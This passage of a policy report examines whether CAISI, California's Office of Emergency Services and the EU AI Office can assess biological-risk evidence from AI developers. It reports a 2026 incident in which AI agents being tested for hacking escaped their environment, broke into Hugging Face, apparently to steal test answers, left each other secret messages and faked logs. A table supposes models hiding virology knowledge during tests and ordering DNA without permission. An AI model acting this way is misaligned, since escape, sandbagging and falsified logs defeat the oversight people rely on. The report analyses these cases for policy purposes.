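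The agreements are voluntary, so CAISI has no legal right to a developer's evidence. If a company's case for releasing a model relies on a laboratory trial or on long conversations with virologists, CAISI can ask for the raw data, but the company can refuse. CAISI can partly compensate by asking the model new questions, but it cannot reconstruct a trial it took no part in.

NIST describes the Chem/Bio team's work as evaluating "computational chemical and biological capabilities", including the prediction and design of biological molecules. The team also builds benchmarks for specialised chemical and biological models, and runs and interprets evaluations that bear on national security. NIST's description does not mention laboratory trials with novices. The Applied Systems team runs uplift studies, but these measure how much AI improves people's productivity at work. CAISI's own biological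 evidence therefore probably comes mostly from computer-based tests.

One advantage of this voluntary system is that CAISI can approach the developers of specialised biological models, which California's SB 53 leaves out. Hopkins cites Evo 2, a model trained on genetic data with about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the California threshold. She argues that a few such models pose risks comparable to those of the largest general-purpose systems, and that CAISI should choose which ones to evaluate and contact their developers itself.

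Hopkins also warns against copying the companies, which run long series of costly biological tests. She recommends that CAISI start with the worst outcomes, especially a pandemic, identify the capabilities that would contribute to them, and build tests for those capabilities. This is sensible advice for a team that may have fewer than ten members. However, CAISI would then say little about smaller attacks, such as a poisoning with a known toxin, which could still meet California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

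The most detailed public example of the center's work in this area is about chemistry. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark developed in partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions written to resemble realistic requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%.

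The models' handling of dangerous questions was more worrying than their scores. They usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A finding like this is useful to officials because it covers the safeguards of many companies, and no single developer's risk report would contain it.

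DualChem also shows how long a good test takes to build. The benchmark appeared 20 months after Scale and the center announced their partnership in February 2025. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government chose to start with chemistry and that the company could do the same in any field officials care about. Scale keeps the finished questions private, and testers can quickly run them on each new model. But a biological version started today would not be ready until mid-2028 if it took as long to build.

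The center's public record on biology is nearly empty. The latest news item on its home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is a general assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It follows a general evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. There is no sign that the center has published a dedicated biological evaluation of a leading American model in 2026. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that CAISI has revealed little about how it evaluates language models.

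### Help from other agencies

CAISI can draw on specialists from across the government through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it convenes. NIST said in May that evaluators from other agencies may take part in tests and that they regularly give feedback through the task force. Tech Jack Solutions' *US CAISI TRAINS Taskforce Reaches 10-Agency Milestone*, a brief on a consultancy's website that relies on NIST for its facts, counts more than ten agencies in the task force, including the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

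If that list is right, the task force gives CAISI a route to people who work on pathogens through NIH, the government's main biomedical research agency. That would matter because the home page's own list of partners names Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence community, but no health agency. The task force's members, the time they give to it and the share of its work that concerns biology are not public.

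The task force also helps CAISI draw on classified knowledge of threats. Lutnick's 2025 mandate gave CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations, but the May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments. An intelligence analyst who knows where a particular group's weapons project got stuck could, in principle, sit beside a CAISI evaluator and ask the model about that step. An outside evaluator could not easily do this. The public record does not show whether anyone has done it for biology.

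IFP expects this borrowing to continue, with CAISI developing tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons together with agencies that already have the expertise, such as Homeland Security or Energy. This would save CAISI from competing for scarce specialists, but it makes the center's biological work depend on the staffing of other agencies, which have their own priorities and cuts.

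### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most capable models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers cyber capabilities but not biology. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

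The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in signals intelligence and cybersecurity, decides which models are covered. The responsible agencies must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among other bodies. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or any other requirement for government approval.

A model that could guide a novice through making a virus but was poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the order. This gap may be narrower in practice, because the strongest models tend to be good at both. The government would have up to a month of access to a model that qualifies because of its cyber skills, and the order does not prevent CAISI from testing the model's biological capabilities during that time under its own agreement with the company. But the order does not call for this testing, and its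 benchmark does not measure biological capabilities.

The agencies finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August. It was still confidential more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it includes biological tests that the order does not mention. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

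The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations. Any extra work the order creates for CAISI would have to be funded from the budget described above.

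Another objection is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency in a position to catch its errors. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These private organisations work for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Liu suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, because they have worked on AI and cybersecurity. The proposal would strengthen the cyber review. To do the same for biology, the government would first have to extend the review to biological risks, then choose assessors with experience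 in that field.

### Leadership, publication and influence

CAISI has had three heads in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had only then realised where he used to work. His successor, Chris Fall, had previously run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months, although *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) notes that a department official told reporters the appointment had been interim from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also been the center's acting head. In November it still had no permanent leader.

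CAISI's chain of command is also changing. NIST's careers page describes CAISI as a research unit that reports to the NIST director. On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays the story, adds that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the center. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

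These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. But the accounts agree on the direction. A White House official told The Information the reason was that coordination with Commerce had gone badly and the administration wanted the center's leaders closer to where it makes decisions.

Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. In biology, the risk of interference is greatest when a finding is uncertain and inconvenient, such as a test suggesting that an American model about to be released gives novices moderate help. An official who wanted the release to go ahead could describe the result as inconclusive, which might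 even be defensible, without having to suppress it.

Publication would make that harder to do unnoticed, but it has largely stopped. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration prevented CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and by August members of Congress were asking why. If the GLM-5.2 assessment was among the last to appear, the stop came no earlier than the middle of June, because Z.ai released the model on 16 June. Scale still published DualChem in October, but the center's own judgements of particular models no longer appear.

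Some secrecy is justified, because detailed biological results are hazardous and companies will not hand over unreleased models if details about the models leak. However, the center could disclose that it tested a model for biological risk, what kinds of tests it used and what it concluded overall without revealing anything hazardous. Companies already publish more than that about themselves.

CAISI has a good reputation among specialists. Transformer describes its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington and mentions Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI had the expertise to evaluate leading models for national security risks (*Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give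 CAISI more money and support. Developers have some interest in a friendly, voluntary evaluator, so their praise is weaker evidence than Transformer's. But they would have little reason to send unreleased models to a team they thought incompetent.

CAISI's influence is harder to see. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. This may partly reflect what companies choose to mention, or work that CAISI did in classified settings. The limits of its influence were clearer in June, when the Commerce Department temporarily blocked Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Yet by Transformer's account, the outcome depended mainly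 on a contest among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. Neither government officials nor companies are legally required to heed CAISI.

That dispute was about cyber capabilities. A biological finding would probably reach the same officials, but fewer of them would have the background to question it. The president's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, is considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims for itself. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that officials were not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He did not say what part CAISI would play.

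### What a fuller program would cost

IFP estimated the cost of the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 announcement assigned to CAISI. A "limited" version of the center, costing $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations, including for biological risk, and set baseline standards. An "equipped" version could carry out every task for up to $84 million.

| Task in the equipped version | Annual cost |
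|---|---|
| Bringing leading AI researchers into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing (the remainder) | About $32 million |
| Total | Up to $84 million |

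Building and running tests alone would cost $38.3 million, about two and a half times the center's total funding for 2026. Based on IFP's percentages, computing would cost almost $6 million, more than half of the center's annual appropriation. Even the limited version would cost $11 million more than the center's total 2026 funding.

IFP's estimate applies one high salary to all staff, which by its own account overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. IFP consulted people at AI evaluation organisations and used the British institute as a comparison, so the result partly reflects how those bodies already work. IFP also wants CAISI to grow, but Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to give the center a permanent legal basis, arrived at a similar figure of about $100 million a year. He withdrew an amendment to provide that amount,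 saying it was impossible to know yet exactly what CAISI would need.

Actual proposals are closer to the limited version. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year, the most that House spending rules currently allow but less than IFP's minimum.

None of these figures separates out spending on biology. At IFP's rate, ten more biologists would cost about $3.5 million a year, plus computing and secure rooms. That is a third of the current appropriation but a small fraction of $84 million. A government that cared mainly about biological risk could therefore improve this part of CAISI's work substantially without paying for the whole program. It would have to find the biologists and count the time of specialists at Homeland Security or Energy, whose salaries are not in IFP's total.

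To get around the hiring problem, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Commerce sponsor a new federally funded research center, the National AI Laboratory, which could pay salaries closer to those in industry. The laboratory would work alongside CAISI and, among other tasks, study attacks that extract dangerous information from models, including information about biological weapons. A small version with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. Recent centers of this type have taken about 18 months to set up, so the laboratory would not be ready in time to study the models that companies release next year.

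### The export-control bureau

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed the 2024 reporting rule, also has some knowledge of biology. It licenses exports of dangerous pathogens and toxins and of equipment such as fermenters, which requires staff who can tell a risky strain or machine from an ordinary one. The bureau has not made public how many biologists it employs or what role, if any, they have in evaluating AI models.

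Licensing officers' knowledge would help with only part of a risk report. An officer who knows why a particular fermenter is on the control list can say whether an attacker would need one and how hard it would be to buy, but may not be able to judge whether a language model's advice on using it is sound, or whether a test revealed the model's full capabilities. CAISI's evaluators are better placed to judge both. In a 2025 statement, Lutnick told CAISI to collaborate regularly with the bureau, but there is no public sign of a joint biological evaluation.

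The connection became more important in June 2026, when the department used export controls to block Anthropic's models. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, took part in the discussions. If the department considered the same step because of a biological risk, its lawyers would need a technical case that the model's capabilities justified the controls. The Federation of American Scientists wants its proposed laboratory to supply such assessments because it says export controls on AI require deep technical expertise within the government. Until such a laboratory exists, the bureau would have to get the biological part of the case from CAISI's small team or from another department.

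## California's Office of Emergency Services as a reader of AI reports

The law requires AI developers to report to Cal OES but not to CAISI. However, Cal OES receives documents rather than models, and AI is a very small part of its work. It coordinates California's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters, distributes state and federal grants, and carries out the state's homeland security strategy.

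### A cybersecurity center's portal

The SB 53 portal is on the web page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), where Cal OES also offers public bodies free membership of a network that shares information about cyber threats. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director in charge of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told state legislators on 10 August 2026 that the center's mission is to protect California's economy, critical infrastructure and computer networks by making cyber incidents less likely and less harmful (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

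A cybersecurity center is a sensible place to send some of the reports that SB 53 requires, because the Act covers stolen model weights, models that escape their developers' control, and cyberattacks that models carry out on their own. Cal-CSIC's analysts are well placed to judge whether a company has fixed the vulnerability that let someone steal its model, but their mission doesn't prepare them to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

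Other parts of Cal OES could help with some biological reports. Snow's division also includes the State Threat Assessment Center. The center works on threats such as terrorism, so its analysts would be better suited than Cal-CSIC's to a report about a suspected attacker. Cal OES also runs the California Specialized Training Institute, which teaches emergency responders to handle hazardous materials. An instructor there may know how to contain a release of a dangerous substance, but assessing an uplift trial takes different knowledge.

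The Act requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers but only allows it to review those from the public, according to a bill analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). If a graduate student got a chatbot to produce pathogen protocols and reported it, Cal OES would not have to review the report. Company employees who work on these risks and believe their employer is concealing a danger can report it to the Attorney General, who may forward the report to Cal OES but does not have to. Cal OES might therefore never see the most candid account of a biological risk.

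Cal OES has no duty to review the internal-use summaries, but Snow told legislators that the summaries would help Cal-CSIC identify patterns of risk that "threat actors may seek to exploit". Cybersecurity centers normally use incoming information this way. But if a company reported in a summary that its own scientists could now use an unreleased model to redesign a virus, and that it considered the risk acceptable, the state would need to know whether the company was right, which it could not learn by looking for patterns across filings.

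### Two positions for SB 53

The governor's budget for 2026–27 requested two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to implement SB 53. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) says the money was to set up the two reporting mechanisms, one for incidents and one for internal-use summaries. The request does not mention evaluating what companies send, or hiring a biologist or any other scientist. In March, the subcommittee's staff recommended leaving the request open, so the final budget may have been different.

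Cal OES has about 1,900 positions and a $3 billion budget, so SB 53 would account for roughly one position in a thousand. The same agenda lists three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. The Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53 and handles whistleblower reports, requested eight positions and $2.2 million for the first year, four times as many positions as were planned for receiving companies' filings.

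Part of the reason is how the bill passed. The administration told the subcommittee that late amendments had kept Cal OES's costs out of the bill's fiscal analysis. The amendments were printed about a week before the Assembly committee's hearing on 11 September 2025. Legislators had a rough estimate of enforcement costs but no comparable estimate for Cal OES, which would read the reports.

Two people may still be enough to get through the filings. Together they would work about 3,600 hours a year, or 60 hours per summary if 15 companies (the most that Commerce expected its 2024 rule to cover) each sent four summaries a year. Running the portal and briefing companies would take some of that time, but fewer than 15 companies are likely to meet SB 53's revenue test. The office lacks expertise rather than time. A cybersecurity analyst could spend 60 hours on a summary of virology experiments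 without noticing that the testers had left out the step where novices usually fail.

The California Department of Technology has a supporting role. It has requested one manager, who would be the main contact for Cal OES and the Attorney General, and a one-time $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants, according to an April agenda from the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). The administration expects the department to assess the technical and social risks that frontier models pose to Californians. Some of the $360,000 could pay a biologist for a few months, though the request does not mention one.

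Cal-CSIC's other work on AI is about cybersecurity. The governor's budget requested two more positions and $717,000 in the first year for a playbook on sharing information about AI and cyber threats. That is more money than Cal OES requested for SB 53. On the day Snow testified, Governor Gavin Newsom announced an AI cyber defense program within the center. Both efforts will probably bring in people who understand AI models, and some of them could help test whether a jailbreak works, but these hires will not fill the gap in biology.

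### The August 2026 hearing

Snow appeared before a joint hearing of the Assembly's committees on cybersecurity and on privacy and consumer protection. The California State Assembly's background paper listed three subjects for the hearing, none of them about biology: how AI is changing cyberattack and defense, how researchers measure the risks, and whether the state can protect its own infrastructure.

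Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether any reports had arrived through the portal. Without answering yes or no, he said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on recent incidents and on sharing information, and then that OpenAI's incident had not met SB 53's threshold.

The law had been in force for more than seven months. By the end of June, a large developer on the standard three-month schedule would have had to send the state two internal-use summaries. Snow told the hearing that Cal OES "can receive" such summaries, but did not say that it had received any. SB 53 keeps their contents out of public records, but giving the number received would have revealed very little about them. Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

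Legislators responsible for the law left the hearing without knowing whether companies were filing under it. The portal may still have received reports, because the hearing was about cyberattacks and Snow may have thought the question was only about the incidents under discussion.

He was clearer about Cal-CSIC's preparations. The center was still writing standard operating procedures to give the state clear response options and ensure that the right agencies were "at the table" when a serious report came in. After the summer's incidents, it had briefed AI developers on their reporting duties, and it had more meetings scheduled. A biological emergency reported in the spring would therefore have reached the center before it had finished deciding which agencies to involve.

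Snow also named the organisations with which Cal-CSIC was coordinating:

- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security;
- fusion centers, in which federal, state and local officials share intelligence, both in California and nationally;
- the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, the cyber threat network that Cal OES pays for public bodies to join;
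- operators of critical infrastructure and private cybersecurity firms.

Snow's list of partners includes no health agency, not even California's Department of Public Health. The omission is unsurprising at a hearing about cyber threats, and Cal OES works with health officials in other emergencies. The FBI's inclusion is useful because it also investigates biological attacks. But Snow was describing the partners for AI incidents in general, and a center that is writing its procedures with these partners could easily end up with a contact list suited to hacking rather than biological threats.

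### Why the Hugging Face incident did not count

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and, without anyone directing them, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part, apparently trying to steal the answers to their test. Snow told the hearing that this and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta became public because the companies chose to disclose them.

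His conclusion that the hack fell below the threshold is easy to follow for three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody stole OpenAI's model weights. The harm was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is harder to rule out because it does not require harm. Mission Local, drawing on METR's investigation, reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The Act also requires that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and Cal OES could still argue that this episode did not. It would have to judge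 whether agents that break into another company and cover their tracks demonstrate such a risk.

Cal OES has not published its reasoning. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan listed several of the Act's thresholds, but neither she nor Snow discussed deception. METR published its findings more than two weeks after Snow testified, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this incident did not qualify. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, had declined to classify the incident legally until the company finished its investigation.

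The high threshold was deliberate. The Assembly committee's analysis lists several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Companies therefore don't have to report every failed test, which also limits how much a small office has to read. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

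Defenders of the high threshold can point out that the public learned about the hack anyway. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything the state would receive under SB 53, and she was probably right, given how little the incident form asks for. But a company hacked by an AI agent can discover the intrusion and go public, which puts pressure on the developer to explain. A laboratory trial showing that a model greatly helps novices has no victim to raise the alarm, and everyone who knows the result may work for the developer or its contractors.

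### Biological events below the threshold

SB 53's incident duty misses more than the test results, jailbreaks and uncompleted plots described earlier. Applying the Act's definitions to other biological events gives the following results:

| Event | Must the developer file an incident report? |
|---|---|
| A model hides its knowledge of virology during routine safety tests | Possibly, as deception, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
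| During a test, an AI agent orders synthetic DNA without permission, and nobody gets hurt | No, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that meets the same condition |
| Thieves copy a model's weights to get help with a pathogen | Only if someone dies or suffers injury as a result |
| An attacker follows a model's advice and releases a pathogen, but nobody falls ill | No |
| A poisoning carried out with a model's help seriously injures 12 people | Probably not |
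| A model gives expert-level help with an attack that kills 60 people | Yes, unless the information was publicly available in similar form |
| A specialised model trained only on genetic data designs a dangerous virus | No, because SB 53 does not cover the model |

The failed release is the most worrying of these. It would show that someone was willing to attack, had obtained a pathogen and had found a model that would help. A second attempt might succeed, so police would want to know immediately. A responsible company would probably call them, but SB 53 would not require it to tell anyone.

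The unauthorised DNA order is the closest biological equivalent of the Hugging Face hack. Companies test biological capabilities on models with safeguards removed, as OpenAI did in its hacking tests, and they increasingly give models tools that let them take actions. If Cal OES applied its reasoning about Hugging Face to such an order, it would find no reportable incident, even though the DNA might already have been shipped.

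Whether the poisoning qualifies is less certain than the table shows. The Act applies its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to the risk and does not specify whether the resulting harm must be as large. A prosecutor could argue that an attack aimed at hundreds of people qualifies even if only 12 fall ill. The more natural reading, which a company's lawyers would presumably prefer, is that the harm itself must meet the threshold.

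Officials also need scientific knowledge to apply the threshold. To decide whether a fatal attack was reportable, Cal OES might have to establish that the model gave "expert-level assistance", that it materially contributed to the deaths, and that the attacker could not have found similar information elsewhere. Cal-CSIC's staff could assess the Hugging Face incident with the knowledge they already had, but they would need a microbiologist to check a developer's claim that its model had only repeated a textbook.

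### Triage and the Carnegie report

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) on 10 November to guide the implementation of California's SB 53 and similar laws. Scott Singer led the group that wrote it. The title refers to the approach behind SB 53, in which companies are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

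The Carnegie group counts triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Its advice is timely because Cal-CSIC was still writing its procedures in August. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since moved from the University of Oxford to Cal OES. He has thought in detail about the law the office administers, but there is no sign that he is a biologist or that his job includes reading biological reports.

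Cal-CSIC could send a named specialist every developer filing that mentions a pathogen, a toxin or a biological test. The public could submit far more reports, many of them from people alarmed by an ordinary chatbot answer, so someone with basic training in biology would have to sort those first.

Cal OES would still have to find the specialist and check that SB 53's confidentiality rules allowed that person to see the filing. A virologist on its staff would clearly meet the need-to-know rule for internal-use summaries, but it is less clear whether one borrowed from a university would.

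Better sorting also cannot make up for missing reports, and under the current definitions most of the events in the table would not reach the portal. Ziosi and her co-authors make the more general point that California will have to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government and strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The governor's budget gave Cal OES two positions for the second task, which is the "verify" half of the bargain.

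### Independent verifiers

If the state cannot hire the experts, it could rely on outside organisations that do. Governor Newsom recently signed two laws that are steps toward this. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says he has ordered state agencies to implement both quickly.

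A verification organisation could overcome several of Cal OES's weaknesses. It could employ virologists at market salaries, test a version of the model without safeguards, and read the raw conversations behind a company's conclusions. Cal OES would then receive a second opinion its own staff could understand, such as a statement that the tests were sound but the company had underestimated how much the model would help a novice.

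How well this works depends on the access verifiers receive. OpenAI set the terms for the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. According to Mission Local, it limited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Their report was valuable, but the state could not learn from it whether the company had acted responsibly. A biological verifier working under similar terms might confirm a company's test scores without being allowed to examine whether the company's safeguards would stop an attacker.

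SB 813 also does not appear to require developers to use a verifier, since the state's experts were still recommending mandatory independent testing after Newsom signed it. In 2025, legislators removed a requirement from SB 53 that would have made audits mandatory starting in 2030. If verification is voluntary, a company with an unfavorable biological result would have the least reason to seek it. Verifiers would also recruit from the same small pool of biologists as CAISI and the developers. Unless the rules require verifiers to send their findings to Cal OES, the office could know no more than before.

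### A wider definition of an incident

On 18 November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations for strengthening the state's AI laws, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. The recommendations include more reporting of safety incidents, mandatory state safety standards for every AI company, and independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment. They would also give the state power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

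More incident reporting would address the most obvious flaw in the current system, but how much it helped with biology would depend on how an incident was defined. Newsom announced the changes as a response to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, and to the prospect of AI systems designing their own successors. A definition written with those events in mind could cover another hack like the Hugging Face one, and perhaps the unauthorised DNA order. It would leave out a trial showing that a model helps novices to grow viruses, because in such a trial the model does what its testers ask. The four experts have backgrounds in technology, law, social science and political philosophy, so someone with other expertise would have to point out this gap.

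SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they define the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. To include biological findings, the state could require a report whenever a model reached one of those levels, or whenever the developer could no longer rule out that it had. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to notify California when it began treating a model as having reached CB-1. But a company could avoid reporting by setting its thresholds higher or describing them vaguely, so Cal OES would need someone who could recognise when a company had done this.

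Legislators would have to make this change themselves, because SB 53's built-in review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which companies the Act covers. The review could respond to a point that Kyla Guru of Anthropic made at the hearing. She questioned the computing threshold because one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model. The Act only encourages developers to report incidents with models that are not frontier models.

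They may find some support in the industry. Mission Local reports that OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has called for SB 53 to be strengthened since the hack. Snow said that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature on any changes needed. But the November document is only a set of recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor and the new legislature will decide what to do with it.

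### The first annual report

The public may soon learn a little more about what Cal OES has received. Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The state's online register of agency reports had no filing under *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in August 2026, and there has been no sign of an early one since.

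The report may contain very little. It covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Act covers so few companies that even a line about one biological incident could identify the developer, which would give officials a reason to keep it vague. The Act does not require the report to cover internal-use summaries. Legislators could therefore read that there had been no critical safety incidents in 2026 and still not know whether a company had told the state about a dangerous biological capability.

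Without breaching anyone's confidence, Cal OES could also volunteer how many summaries it received, how many discussed biological risk, and whether a biologist read them. This information would answer the question Bauer-Kahan asked in August and show whether the office needs more staff.

### New York and Illinois

Other states are building similar systems. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and Snow told the August hearing that both states had passed laws very similar to California's. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul said when she announced the final agreement in December 2025 that a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, would oversee the companies. It is unclear how many people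 will read the reports in New York or Illinois, or whether any of them will be biologists. The three states could share a small group of specialists instead of each trying to hire its own, provided their confidentiality rules allowed the same person to read all three states' filings.

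## The EU AI Office's capacity to evaluate biological risk

The AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three recipients. It receives detailed Model Reports, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand further documents and access to the models, both of which CAISI can only request. Whether the Office can judge a biological risk therefore depends largely on whether it has staff who can interpret the material it obtains.

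### Staff

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes her as saying that most of them have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". Other counts of the safety unit are slightly lower, with 36 in late July in Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and 37 at about the same time in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that relays a Politico report.

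The number of staff who work on CBRN risks is not public. The safety unit has to cover the four risks that the Code names: CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If 40 people were split evenly among these, ten would work on CBRN, and some of those might be chemists, nuclear specialists or lawyers. The actual number working on CBRN is probably lower, since so many of the staff come from cybersecurity. Outsiders cannot check this from staff biographies because the Commission does not normally publish the names of junior officials.

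The few senior people whose backgrounds are known are not specialists in biological weapons. Matthieu Delescluse, who heads the safety unit, has a doctorate in neuroscience but spent his career at the Commission on telecoms policy, roaming charges and technology funding. According to tportal, he has no direct experience of AI safety. Simon Möller, who leads the unit's work on the subject, came from Google. The Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is a professor in Oxford's computer science department. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says his work will include supporting the testing and evaluation of models.

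One of the Office's six units, "AI in Health and Life Science", probably promotes medical and scientific applications of AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists the unit without describing its duties, and mentions healthcare and biotechnology only as fields in which the EU wants more use of AI. The unit may still employ people who can read a virology paper, and the safety unit could borrow one of them more easily than it could recruit from outside. There is no public sign that it has done so.

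Virkkunen also said in her reply to Parliament that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that includes the Office, and that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Pisonero Hernández's account of the reply mentions no comparable support on biology.

### Why hiring is hard

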